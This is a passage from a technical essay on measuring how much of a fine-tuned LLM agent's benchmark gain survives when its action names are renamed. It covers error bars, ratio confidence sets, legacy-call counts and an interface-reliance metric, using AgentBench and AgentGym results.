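where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With 200 tasks and a score near 50%, this is 3.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score, and gives the rule for comparing two scores from separate sets of tasks, which is to add the squares of their standard errors and take the square root. For two scores near 50%, the result is 5.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or almost 10 points.

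Qwen3-8B's 5-point gain in ALFWorld therefore has an interval from about −5 to 15, so the training may have helped a little, a lot or not at all.

This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task cancels out that shared difficulty. The tester then calculates the standard error from how much those differences vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. By this rule of thumb, the standard error of Qwen3-8B's gain would be 3.5 points, and the interval would still run from about −2 to 12.

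The base model solved 92 of the 200 tasks and the trained model solved 102. McNemar's test uses only the tasks where the two results differ. Its statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of tasks that went from failed to solved and c is the number that went from solved to failed. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Since b − c is 10 here, the gain is significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than 26 tasks. For example, 18 tasks gained and 8 lost would give 3.85, while 40 gained and 30 lost would give 1.4.

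Even repeated runs of the same agent often don't agree that closely. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% in all ten runs.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. The number of tasks needed is

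n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where d is the smallest gain worth detecting and v is the variance of the per-task difference. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size d. Under Wang's rule of thumb, v is about 0.25 for scores near 50%, so detecting a 5-point gain takes about 785 tasks. With 200 tasks, the smallest gain that a tester could expect to detect is about 10 points. With 20 tasks, as in AgentGym's weather and movie environments, it is about 31.

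Measuring the lost gain takes more data than measuring an ordinary gain because it combines four scores. The tester can calculate the lost gain for each task and find the standard error of their mean. For example, a task counts as 1 if only the trained model solves it, and only with the original names. If the two gains varied independently from task to task, detecting a lost gain of 5 points would take about 1,570 tasks.

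Even so, a large loss can be distinguishable from zero when the original gain is not. Treating the four ALFWorld scores for Qwen3-8B as independent, and each average of two renamings as a single run, gives a standard error of about 7 points for the lost gain. Both simplifications probably make it too large. The lost gain of 17.5 points has a 95% interval from about 4 to 31, which excludes zero. This is one of 40 combinations of model and environment, and about two would be expected to pass such a test by chance alone. But the other three models that Gu and colleagues trained also lost some of their gain in ALFWorld, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

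### What repeated runs add

An agent's score also varies from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. For each combination of model, harness and settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

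The standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. On 200 tasks it would be about 2.4 points, because averaging over fewer tasks removes less of the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Those numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks. Wang distinguishes between noise from variation in an agent's answers and noise from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind, which is enough if the tester wants to know whether a gain survives on these 200 tasks. To make a claim about household tasks in general, the tester also has to account for the second kind, which only more tasks will reduce.

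Repeated runs are still often worthwhile, since Wang found that in paired comparisons the noise from varying answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance was about 11 points when each model was analyzed separately with one answer per problem. Pairing reduced it to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. In Miller's worked example, which uses 198 questions and assumed variances, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

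Ten runs on each of 200 tasks still provide only 200 independent tasks, and renaming the actions doesn't add more. A bootstrap over tasks accounts for this. The tester draws 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each drawn task's results together, across both models, every set of names and every run. The tester then recalculates the lost gain, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of these values. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, covers paired results and repeated answers.

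Tasks that share a template or a setting should also be grouped when calculating the standard error. In Miller's data from a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

None of these methods accounts for variation between training runs. An agent trained with a different random seed might rely more or less on the old names, and a tester can only find out by training more than once.

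### An interval for the surviving share

Putting error bars on S is harder because its denominator, the original gain, is uncertain. If that gain could be close to zero, a small change in it can make S enormous or reverse its sign. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that any method that always produces a finite interval, as the standard bootstrap does, can be badly wrong when the denominator may be zero.

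Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s, avoids the problem by testing possible values of S one at a time. If the true share were s, then the renamed gain minus s times the original gain would be zero apart from noise. For each value of s, the tester calculates

t = (G1 − s·G0) / √(v1 − 2s·c + s²·v0)

where G0 and G1 are the original and renamed gains, v0 and v1 are their squared standard errors, and c is their covariance. The confidence set contains every s for which t is between −1.96 and 1.96.

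von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a way to picture this. Plot the original gain on the horizontal axis and the renamed gain on the vertical one, and draw an ellipse around the point to show the uncertainty. S is the slope of the line from the origin to the point, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all the lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, these slopes form an ordinary interval. If it crosses the axis, some of the lines are vertical or nearly so, and their slopes have no limit. If it contains the origin, every slope is possible and the data say nothing about S.

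The three cases above have very different confidence sets. The calculation treats the four scores as independent and uses the pass-or-fail formula for all of them. That formula usually overstates the error for benchmarks that give partial credit, as SciWorld and WebShop do, so the true intervals are probably narrower.

| Model and environment | S | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.85 |
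| Gemma 3 4B, WebShop | 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | −2.5 | below −0.41 or above 2.18 |

In SciWorld, the training gain clearly shrank, but how much of it survived is uncertain. Reporting only "39% survived" would suggest far more precision than 200 tasks can give. The WebShop interval is narrower, mainly because the original gain was large. That interval includes 1, so the WebShop scores are compatible with no loss.

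The ALFWorld set is in two pieces because the original gain might really be slightly negative. Both gains would then be negative, and their ratio would be a large positive number. The delta method, a common shortcut that approximates the ratio by a straight line, would give a single interval from −7.8 to 2.8. That interval wrongly includes every value between 0 and 1, which Fieller's method rules out. The shortcut works well when the original gain is many times its standard error, as in WebShop.

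Franz warns that publishing S only where its interval is finite undermines the 95% guarantee, which holds only if the unbounded sets count too. It also favours environments where luck raised T0, the trained model's score with the original names, and this makes the surviving share look too small. Publishing the lost gain for every environment avoids this selection.

### Floors, ceilings and averages

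When a base model scores close to zero, as Qwen3-14B did in WebShop, its score can barely fall, even if the renamed version is harder. Any added difficulty then counts as lost gain, and S comes out too low.

When the original gain is near zero, a few tasks can also produce a meaningless ratio. AgentGym's Maze environment has 25 tasks, so each one is worth 4 points. With the original names, Gemma 3 4B solved two tasks before training and one afterwards, a gain of −4 points. With the new names, it solved two before training and an average of 1.5 afterwards, a gain of −2 points. S is therefore −2/−4 = 0.5, which would normally mean that half of the improvement survived, but the model's score fell with both sets of names.

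S can also mislead when a model starts at the maximum score. Qwen3-14B solved every Maze task before training, under all three sets of names, so training could not improve its score. After training, its score fell to 32 with the original names and to an average of 22 with the new ones. Dividing the second loss by the first gives an S of 1.15, which looks like excellent transfer even though the agent had lost most of its skill. Before calculating S, a tester should check that the original gain is positive and clearly larger than its error.

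Even away from the extremes, a one-point drop may not mean the same thing at different score levels. Suppose renaming lowers a base model's score from 50% to 40% and a trained model's from 90% to 80%. Both lose 10 points, so S is 1 and the lost gain is zero. But renaming doubles the trained model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, and raises the base model's by only a fifth, from 50% to 60%. Someone comparing failure rates could reasonably conclude that training made the agent more sensitive to names. There is no formula for deciding which scale is right, so the four scores should always appear beside S.

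Averaging over renamings can distort both S and raw scores. For Gemma 3 4B in WebShop, S is 0.68 with synonyms and 1.03 with symbols, so the average of 0.85 doesn't accurately describe either. The trained agent scored 50.6 when `click` became `press` and 75.0 when it became `z2`, so it scored lower with the name that kept the original meaning.

Two sets of names are also a very small sample of the possible ones. The bootstrap over tasks measures how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, but not how much it depends on the choice of names, such as `press` rather than `select` or `tap`. Testing several sets of synonyms would measure this, and the lowest score is worth reporting alongside the average.

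S is more informative when reported separately for each environment than when combined into one figure. Averaging S over environments can let one small denominator dominate the result. Qwen3-8B's shares are 0.39 in SciWorld, −2.5 in ALFWorld and 0.91 in WebShop, and their average is −0.40. Adding up the gains before dividing gives a more sensible 0.62, but WebShop supplies most of the total because its gain was by far the largest.

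### Counting tasks instead of points

S compares averages, so it can't show whether the same tasks stay solved. After a renaming, an agent might fail half of its newly solved tasks, solve an equal number of others that it had failed before, and still have an S of 1. With results for individual tasks, the tester can take the tasks that the base model failed and the trained model solved, and count how many the trained model still solves under the new names.

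The simple version of this count makes losses look too large. Suppose training did nothing, and the original and trained models each have a 50% chance of solving any task. After one run each on 200 tasks, about 50 tasks will look newly solved. The trained model will solve only about 25 of them on its next attempt, even if no names change, because it solved them by chance the first time.

A second run with the original names corrects for this. If 60 tasks look newly solved, and the trained model solves 48 of them in the second run and 36 with the new names, the 36 should be compared with 48 rather than 60, which means three quarters of the repeatable successes survived. The base model also needs new runs on the same 60 tasks, since it may have failed some of them by chance. If it now solves 12 with each set of names, the formula for S gives (36 − 12) / (48 − 12), or two thirds.

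With more runs of each task, the tester can define a solved task more strictly. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call a task consistently solved if every run succeeds, and apply McNemar's test to the tasks that enter or leave this group when the conditions change. They also apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successful runs per task, which can detect a drop from three successes to two.

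In one experiment, two of three runs used a desktop with cosmetic changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, but the number of consistently solved tasks fell by 20, a statistically significant change. GPT-5 lost 10 such tasks, which was not significant. Renaming actions could likewise leave an agent's average almost unchanged but make it less dependable on tasks it used to solve every time.

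Gu and colleagues' tables contain only averages, so calculating a task-level share for their agents would require the logs of individual runs. Testers who keep such logs can also use them to choose which transcripts to read first. The most useful transcripts are from tasks that the trained agent always solves with the old names and never with the new ones.

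## Agents trained on recorded runs

Most of the evidence on how well gains from trajectory fine-tuning survive new names comes from Gu and colleagues, who ran PIPE's three sets of names on all 16 environments. In the six AgentBench environments, they tested agents that other researchers had released but not the models those agents started from. In the ten AgentGym environments, they trained four models themselves and tested them before and after training, so readers can calculate the share of the gain that survived.

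The released agents include Zeng and colleagues' AgentLM, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and Agent-FLAN, a competing model from 2024. Both were trained from Llama 2 on nearly the same recorded runs, about 1,850 across the six environments.

For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 14,350 recorded runs. Each environment has between 215 runs (Maze) and 3,930 (WebShop). They updated all of each model's parameters in a single pass through the runs.

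### Large drops in AgentBench

AgentLM-13B scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original action names. Its score fell to 4.4 when `search` and `click` became `query` and `select`, and to 3.1 when symbols replaced them. AgentLM-70B solved 42% of the database tasks with the original names, 2% with synonyms and 13.3% with symbols. With 300 database tasks, the standard error of the 42% score is below 3 points, so the drops are too large to be due to chance.

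These are raw drops in score. Without Llama 2's scores under the new names, the exact share of the gain that survived is unknown, but it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit. Zeng and colleagues measured the 13B Llama 2 at 7.2 in WebShop, which would make AgentLM-13B's gain about 54 points. Llama 2 can't score below zero in the renamed shop, so the gain there can't exceed 4.4 points with synonyms, or about 8% of the original. The 7.2 comes from a different set-up, but Llama 2 would have to score far higher than that under the original names to change the conclusion. The same method gives an upper limit for AgentLM-70B's database gain of 6% with synonyms and 41% with symbols.

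An agent can adopt the new action names and still fail, as one did in a database task. It was asked how many medals the United States had won, and could either `Execute` a database query or `Reply` with an answer. It used `Reply` correctly but without querying the database first, and it answered "Total", a column heading. It then invented two more user questions and answered those with column headings too.

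Tajdini and colleagues replicated this collapse in October 2026, measuring a fall from 78.9 to 5.5 for AgentLM-7B. They used the synonyms `find` and `press`, so the collapse doesn't depend on one awkward pair. By the same rough method, at most about 7% of this agent's gain survived.

The ALFWorld results in AgentBench are harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues reported success rates of 84%, 76% and 86% for the three AgentLM models. In Gu and colleagues' runs, the same models scored 5%, 40% and 50% with the original action names. Some other difference between the two set-ups therefore lowered each score by at least 36 points before any renaming. It could be the prompt, the way the harness presents earlier turns, or the handling of malformed output. The model that starts at 5% also can't drop by more than 5 points when the names change.

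### Why Agent-FLAN may have lost less

Agent-FLAN, whose developers had set out to fix a related problem, was often less affected than AgentLM in these tests. In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the recorded text. The loss on the fixed parts of the format soon fell to 0.04, while the loss on the content stayed at 0.54. They concluded that models quickly overfit to the format and learn too little of the reasoning.

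To address this, Chen and colleagues rewrote 90% of the agent data as ordinary conversation and left the other 10% in the old format. In the conversational data, the model explains what it will do and supplies the details over several turns, instead of filling in a template with a thought, an action and its inputs. Agent-FLAN and AgentLM both trained on 351 WebShop runs, so the new format may be what helped. But Chen and colleagues also added examples of when not to use a tool and 22,867 runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks with many different tools, so the comparison with AgentLM can't separate the effects of these changes.

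The Agent-FLAN paper's other evidence is weaker. It reports how often a model wrote markers such as "Thought:" or "Action:" when the user only needed a plain answer. The rate was 18.1% for a model trained with Zeng and colleagues' method, 9.9% for Agent-FLAN and 21.7% for Llama 2 without agent training, so agent training had reduced this fault.

### How much of the gain survived in AgentGym

Gu and colleagues conclude that the gains from trajectory fine-tuning only partly transfer. Their AgentGym scores can be used to check this directly. The table gives the surviving share S for the two environments where all four models gained a lot from training. The renamed gain is the average over synonyms and symbols.

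| Environment | Model | Original gain | Renamed gain | S, synonyms | S, symbols | S, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | Gemma 3 4B | 33.9 | 10.3 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 46.0 | 21.1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 26.1 | 10.3 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 26.6 | 9.2 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| WebShop | Gemma 3 4B | 57.4 | 49.0 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 70.5 | 64.2 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
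| | Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 73.3 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The summary is right for SciWorld and, if anything, understates the loss. Each of the four models lost more than half of its gain, or between 16 and 25 points. A rough 95% interval for the loss, treating the four scores as independent, excludes zero for every model.

In WebShop, between 85% and 93% of the gain survived, so "partially" is misleading. The four models lost between 6 and 8.5 points of gain, and the interval for each loss includes zero. The fact that all four lost some of the gain suggests a small real loss, but the results come from the same 200 requests, so they aren't four independent tests.

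In ALFWorld, little or none of the gain survived. An earlier study is more informative about this environment because its agents had improved far more.

### Reworded commands in ALFWorld

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, trained versions of Llama 3 8B on two existing sets of recorded runs, AgentGym's and Agent-FLAN's, both of which include ALFWorld. They then tested these models on ALFWorld after rewording its commands in four ways that changed the words or their order but kept the meaning. They also tested their own agent, AgentRefine, which had never trained on ALFWorld. GPT-4o wrote its training runs, which were set in a wide variety of invented environments and included mistakes that the agent then corrected.

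The table gives success rates in percent. The surviving shares are calculated from the averages over the four rewordings.

| Agent | Original commands | Range over four rewordings | Average | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4 | 17.9 to 24.6 | 20.9 | |
| Trained on AgentGym's runs | 61.9 | 29.1 to 49.2 | 37.5 | 0.42 |
| Trained on Agent-FLAN's runs | 67.2 | 21.6 to 52.2 | 38.2 | 0.39 |
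| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 45.5 to 54.5 | 50.4 | 1.32 |

The two agents that had trained on ALFWorld kept about two fifths of their gains, close to the SciWorld results in PIPE. These shares are approximate because the untrained scores come from the chat version of Llama 3, while the agents were fine-tuned from the version without chat training. If that version had scored zero throughout, the shares would be about three fifths.

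Of the three trained agents, AgentRefine scored lowest with the original commands and had the highest average with the reworded ones. Its share is above 1 because its score rose slightly when the commands changed.

Fu and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their claim that agents trained on ALFWorld only memorise which action follows which observation. The agent trained on Agent-FLAN's runs fell to 21.6% under one rewording, no better than the untrained model, but still reached 52.2% under another. If it had only memorised its actions, its scores under the two rewordings would have been low and much closer together.

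Fu and colleagues report that success fell by an average of 25.6 points for the agent trained on AgentGym's runs and 30.4 points for the one trained on Agent-FLAN's. These averages include the unchanged environment, which makes the fall look smaller, and a fifth condition in which they retrained the agents without the ALFWorld data, which makes it look larger. The four rewordings alone give similar average falls of 24.4 and 29.0 points.

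Agent-FLAN did badly here, although it had often held up better than AgentLM in PIPE. The two findings are compatible because PIPE's AgentBench version of ALFWorld keeps the original household commands, whereas Fu and colleagues reworded them. They also describe a SciWorld attempt in which Agent-FLAN used ALFWorld's `go to` format to try to visit a drawer and a countertop, neither of which exists in SciWorld.

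### Environments where training didn't help

In several AgentGym environments, training made the models worse under the original names, so there was no gain for renaming to remove. This was clearest in Wordle, where Gemma 3 12B fell from 44% to 8%, Qwen3-8B from 88% to 20%, and Qwen3-14B from 100% to 32%. Gemma 3 4B solved one of the 25 puzzles before training and none after. Qwen3-14B's drop in Maze was just as large. Three of the four models also got worse at the weather tasks, but those results are less certain because there were only 20 tasks.

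The scores may have dropped because imitation replaced a way of reasoning that already worked. Qwen3-14B had solved every Wordle and Maze task before training, so the recordings could not improve its scores on them. Nobody has tested this explanation. Renaming did not cause the drops, because the names hadn't changed.

Renaming hurt trained and untrained models about equally in two environments that Gu and colleagues discuss, TextCraft and SQLGym (a test of writing database queries). They suggest that these environments leave little room for interface shortcuts, because they have few actions and the tasks make clear what to do. A simpler explanation could be that the gains from training were too small and uncertain for renaming to remove much. Training changed the four models' TextCraft scores by 12, 8, 2 and −2 points on 100 tasks, and their SQLGym scores by −4, −2, −2.5 and 7.5 points on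 200 tasks.

### Why WebShop collapses in one benchmark and survives in the other

The two WebShop results are the most puzzling contrast in these studies. With `find` and `press` as the new action names, AgentLM-7B scored 5.5 in the replication, while the four models trained on AgentGym's runs scored between 50.6 and 84.0. The shop and the new names were the same, so these can't explain the difference. Several explanations are plausible, but all are conjecture.

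Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn what actions mean when they have many recordings and few actions to learn, and fall back on shortcuts when they have many actions and little data. AgentGym has 3,930 recorded runs for WebShop's two actions and 2,120 for SciWorld's 26 commands. AgentBench has 351 for WebShop. The explanation fits the AgentGym results and the difference between AgentGym and AgentBench on WebShop. But it isn't obvious why more WebShop recordings would help, since they all use the same two action names. AgentBench's database environment also counts against the explanation. It has 538 runs for two actions, and Gu and colleagues cite it as one of the easier cases, yet AgentLM-70B's score there fell from 42% to 2%.

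The base models may matter more. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025, and the newer models were probably trained much more to follow tool descriptions before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the four, also lost the most with synonyms. But size alone doesn't protect an agent, because all three AgentLM models, including the 70B one, scored 3.1 or less with symbols. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on AgentBench's runs and testing it in the renamed shop would help separate the effect of the base model from that of the data. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on those runs but report its results only for the database and operating system environments.

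Using a wrong action name might also do more harm in AgentBench than in AgentGym, though perhaps not in WebShop, where an invalid action does nothing according to AgentBench's prompt. Liu and colleagues list invalid actions and invalid formats among the reasons an AgentBench attempt can end, so a wrong name could end an attempt there. Agents can recover from wrong names in AgentGym. With synonyms, Gemma 3 4B tried an old name about four times per request and still scored 50.6.

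Two other findings make it doubtful that AgentLM is unable to stop writing `click`. When Gu and colleagues let agents choose between the old and new names, AgentLM-13B and 70B showed no preference for the old ones in WebShop. AgentLM-7B still scored 75.7 with the neutral numbered names in Tajdini and colleagues' adapter. The agent could have ignored those names without penalty if the adapter also accepted the old ones. But if the adapter accepted only the new names, the agent can use unfamiliar names well in some formats, and its collapse with `find` and `press` needs a more specific explanation than a fixed habit.

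### Length of training and other limits

The surviving gain also depends on when training stops. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench's runs for eight passes and tested it after each one. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, but later passes recovered much of the loss. In the operating system environment, the recovery was weaker and appeared mainly when the new names were symbols. In SciWorld, both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B still had a large gap between their scores with the original and new names after eight passes. The surviving shares in AgentGym come from models trained for a single pass, so further training could raise or lower them.

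The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The ones Gu and colleagues trained have 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the only larger agent, AgentLM-70B, is built on a 2023 model. It would be unwise to apply a surviving share of 0.4 to a current frontier model, which has far more general ability and was trained differently.

Each result also comes from a single training run. Four models from two families lost more than half of their gains in SciWorld, so that finding probably doesn't depend on one unlucky run. The differences between models are much less certain. Gemma 3 12B kept 46% of its SciWorld gain and Qwen3-14B kept 35%, but retraining either model could reverse their order.

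## Finding out why a gain was lost

The surviving share may be low because the agent keeps using the old action names, writes the new ones in a form the harness rejects, or uses them correctly but makes worse decisions. A tester can often tell these causes apart by reading some failed attempts, which takes no new runs. Counting calls to the old names takes little more work, and further experiments are needed only if the counts leave the cause unclear.

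### Reading the failed attempts

In Gu and colleagues' dress-shirt search, for example, the agent writes `click` again after the environment returns an instruction to use `press`. Before its first call, the agent writes that it should select the matching filters. That plan is reasonable and the options it picks fit it, so only the command name is wrong.

An ALFWorld attempt fails in nearly the same way. The agent has to inspect a CD with a desk lamp, reasons that the CD is probably on the desk, and writes `go to desk 1`. The environment returns an error message with the correct command, `navigate to`. The agent then writes `go to drawer 1`, changing the destination but keeping the rejected command. Trying the drawer would make sense if the agent had searched the desk and found nothing, which suggests that it treated the error message as the result of a valid action.

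Lv and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their map environment. In one test, a tool returns an error message stating that it is obsolete and giving the name of its replacement. The error lowered the accuracy of untrained Qwen2.5-7B by 8.5% and that of the fine-tuned versions by 45% to 48%. In the transcripts, the fine-tuned model tended to treat the message as confirmation that its call had worked, then invented a result to continue. Lv and colleagues suggest this happens because the training recordings contain only successful calls, so the model never has to act on a correction.

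A transcript in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) shows an agent recovering from a renamed tool. The agent calls `PythonInterpreter` to calculate a percentage change in the price of coffee and receives a deprecation error. It repeats this in its next thought, switches to `Execute_Python_Script`, gets the answer, and updates its own description of the tool. An agent like this loses one round because of the renaming, while the shirt buyer could lose all of them.

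Other transcripts show failures unrelated to old names. The database agent that answered "Total" when asked for a number of medals had just written that it should look up the "Total" column for the United States. It used no old names, so a count of them would be zero for this attempt.

Researchers choose striking transcripts to print, so a tester should draw a random sample of failures. The sample should include some attempts by the base model, which may make the same mistakes.

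### Counting calls to the old names

A *legacy call* is an attempt to use an old action name after the tester has replaced it. Gu and colleagues measured the average number of legacy calls per task in the ten AgentGym environments. In SciWorld with action names replaced by synonyms, Gemma 3 4B made 0.15 legacy calls per task before fine-tuning and 13.2 afterwards. The recorded runs for SciWorld average about 20 rounds, so 13 rejected calls could use up much of an attempt.

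The table gives the counts after fine-tuning in the three environments where Gu and colleagues' agents gained or lost most. Before fine-tuning, none of these four models averaged more than 0.43 in any of these columns.

| Fine-tuned model | SciWorld, synonyms | SciWorld, symbols | ALFWorld, synonyms | ALFWorld, symbols | WebShop, synonyms | WebShop, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.22 | 14.27 | 5.51 | 2.08 | 4.02 | 0.09 |
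| Gemma 3 12B | 8.27 | 11.37 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.69 | 6.70 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.90 | 5.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

In SciWorld, the two Gemma models made the most legacy calls and lost the most gain, about 24 points each, compared with about 16 and 17 for the Qwen models. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but a habit of writing old names would produce this pattern.

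In the WebShop columns, Gemma 3 4B wrote far more old names with `press` than with `z2`, which helps to explain its lower score with `press`. Perhaps a word close in meaning to `click` makes the model more likely to write `click`, while a symbol makes it refer back to the list of actions. But this can't be the full explanation, because in SciWorld all four models wrote more old names with symbols than with synonyms.

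A low count of legacy calls can also rule out the habit of using old names as the cause of a drop. Gemma 3 12B's WebShop score fell by 9.8 points when symbols replaced the names, but it averaged only 0.01 legacy calls per request, or about two in 200 requests, which is too few to explain the drop. The base model lost 5.2 points under the same symbols, so it's more likely that the symbols made the shop harder to use.

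High counts also need to be compared with the base model's. SQLGym's only "action" is the label `sql` that opens a code block, and PIPE changes this label to `query`. Gemma 3 4B used the old label 6.9 times per task before fine-tuning and 0.4 times after. The label is a standard way to mark database code, so the base model had probably learned it from ordinary programming text. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's count from almost zero to 2.3.

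The average number of mistakes per task doesn't distinguish an agent that makes one mistake in every attempt from one that gets stuck in a loop in a few. Lv and colleagues measure looping with the score e^−(n − 1), where n is the number of repeated invalid calls. One failed call followed by a correct one scores 1, two failed calls score 0.37 and three score 0.14. Because the score falls so fast, it barely separates five failures from thirteen. The tester should therefore also report the share of attempts with any legacy call and the share in which the agent repeated one after a correction.

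### Measuring which name the agent prefers

Legacy calls show what an agent does when the old name fails, while *Interface Reliance* (IR) measures which name it chooses when both work. To measure IR, Gu and colleagues list every action under its original name and its synonym, both of which run the same operation. In their knowledge-base environment, for instance, the prompt lists `get_relations`, with `list_relations` given as an alias on the line below.

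*BiasBusters* (2025) found that, even without training on a benchmark, models choose some tools more often than others that do the same job. They also choose tools in certain positions in the prompt more often. Rewording the prompt changed which tools they chose most but did not remove the bias. Gu and colleagues therefore run the whole test twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first.

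The formula is

IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (oₖ + α) / (sₖ + α) ] )

where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of calls to the original names and the synonyms in task k. The constant α, which is 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero. Averaging the logarithms and then reversing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the ratios. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and a value above 1 means that the agent leans towards the original names.

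Gu and colleagues explain their choice of mean with two patterns they often saw when GPT-3.5 followed instructions in BabyAI, a grid world. In one task, the agent calls the original names 20 times and never calls the synonyms. In another, it never calls an original name and calls a synonym once. The smoothed ratios are 21/1 = 21 and 1/2 = 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which comes almost entirely from the first task. Their geometric mean is √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2.

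Agents tend to keep using whichever name they use first, so a long task easily produces an extreme ratio. The geometric mean reduces the effect of such tasks but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the agent chose each name in one task out of two, yet IR is 3.2. The share of tasks in which the agent mostly used the original names, here one half, is useful to report alongside IR.

Gu and colleagues also report arithmetic means for comparison, but that table seems to have the ratios inverted. It gives 0.25 for the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B in SciWorld, where IR, the geometric mean, is 7.69. An arithmetic mean of positive numbers can't be smaller than their geometric mean.

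The paper combines the two prompt orders in two ways. The main text averages each task's counts over the two runs and then applies the formula. An appendix applies the formula to each run and then averages the two logarithms. Suppose an agent's counts for one task are (20, 0) with the original names first and (0, 1) with the synonyms first. The first method gives (10 + 1)/(0.5 + 1), or 7.3, and the second gives 3.2. Anyone comparing new results with the published results has to know which method produced the published ones.

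### What the IR values show

In SciWorld, all four base models had an IR below 1, and all four fine-tuned ones were well above it.

| Model | SciWorld, before | SciWorld, after | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 7.69 | 0.99 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 4.20 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 3.94 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

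Gemma 3 4B has the highest value after training, but Gemma 3 12B changed most from its base model, going from a strong preference for the synonyms to a strong preference for the original names. A high IR is hard to interpret without a base model for comparison. For example, GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues did not train, had an IR of 2.72 in AgentBench's operating system environment, where the choice is between names such as `bash` and `exec`. AgentLM-13B's IR there was 1.38.

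The highest published value is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B in AgentBench's ALFWorld, and it concerns the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`, not the household commands. It depends heavily on the smoothing parameter α, rising to 29.8 when α is 0.5 and falling to 8.3 when α is 2. An agent that used the original labels about 14 or 15 times in every task and never used the synonyms would get almost exactly these three values. The result is therefore strong evidence that the agent used the original labels almost exclusively, but its size mostly reflects how long the attempts were. Gu and colleagues call their results highly consistent across values of α, which is true of the direction but not the magnitude.

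### When IR is neutral and the score still collapses

In AgentBench's WebShop, IR was 1.00 for AgentLM-13B and 0.93 for AgentLM-70B, although both agents' scores collapsed when the actions were renamed. Gu and colleagues take values near 1 as a sign of weak preference. Even if that is correct, an agent with a weak preference may still be unable to work with the new names alone.

Several kinds of behaviour produce an IR of 1. An agent may use both names equally often. It may instead copy whichever name comes first in the prompt, so the two prompt orders cancel out. It may also make no recognisable calls, since (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) is 1. The tester can separate these cases by reporting the raw counts for each prompt order, along with the agent's task score when both names work. Gu and colleagues' tables don't include that score. If AgentLM-13B scores as well as usual when both names work and uses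 both freely, a fixed reliance on `click` is unlikely to explain its collapse, and the tester should look for a fault in the strict version.

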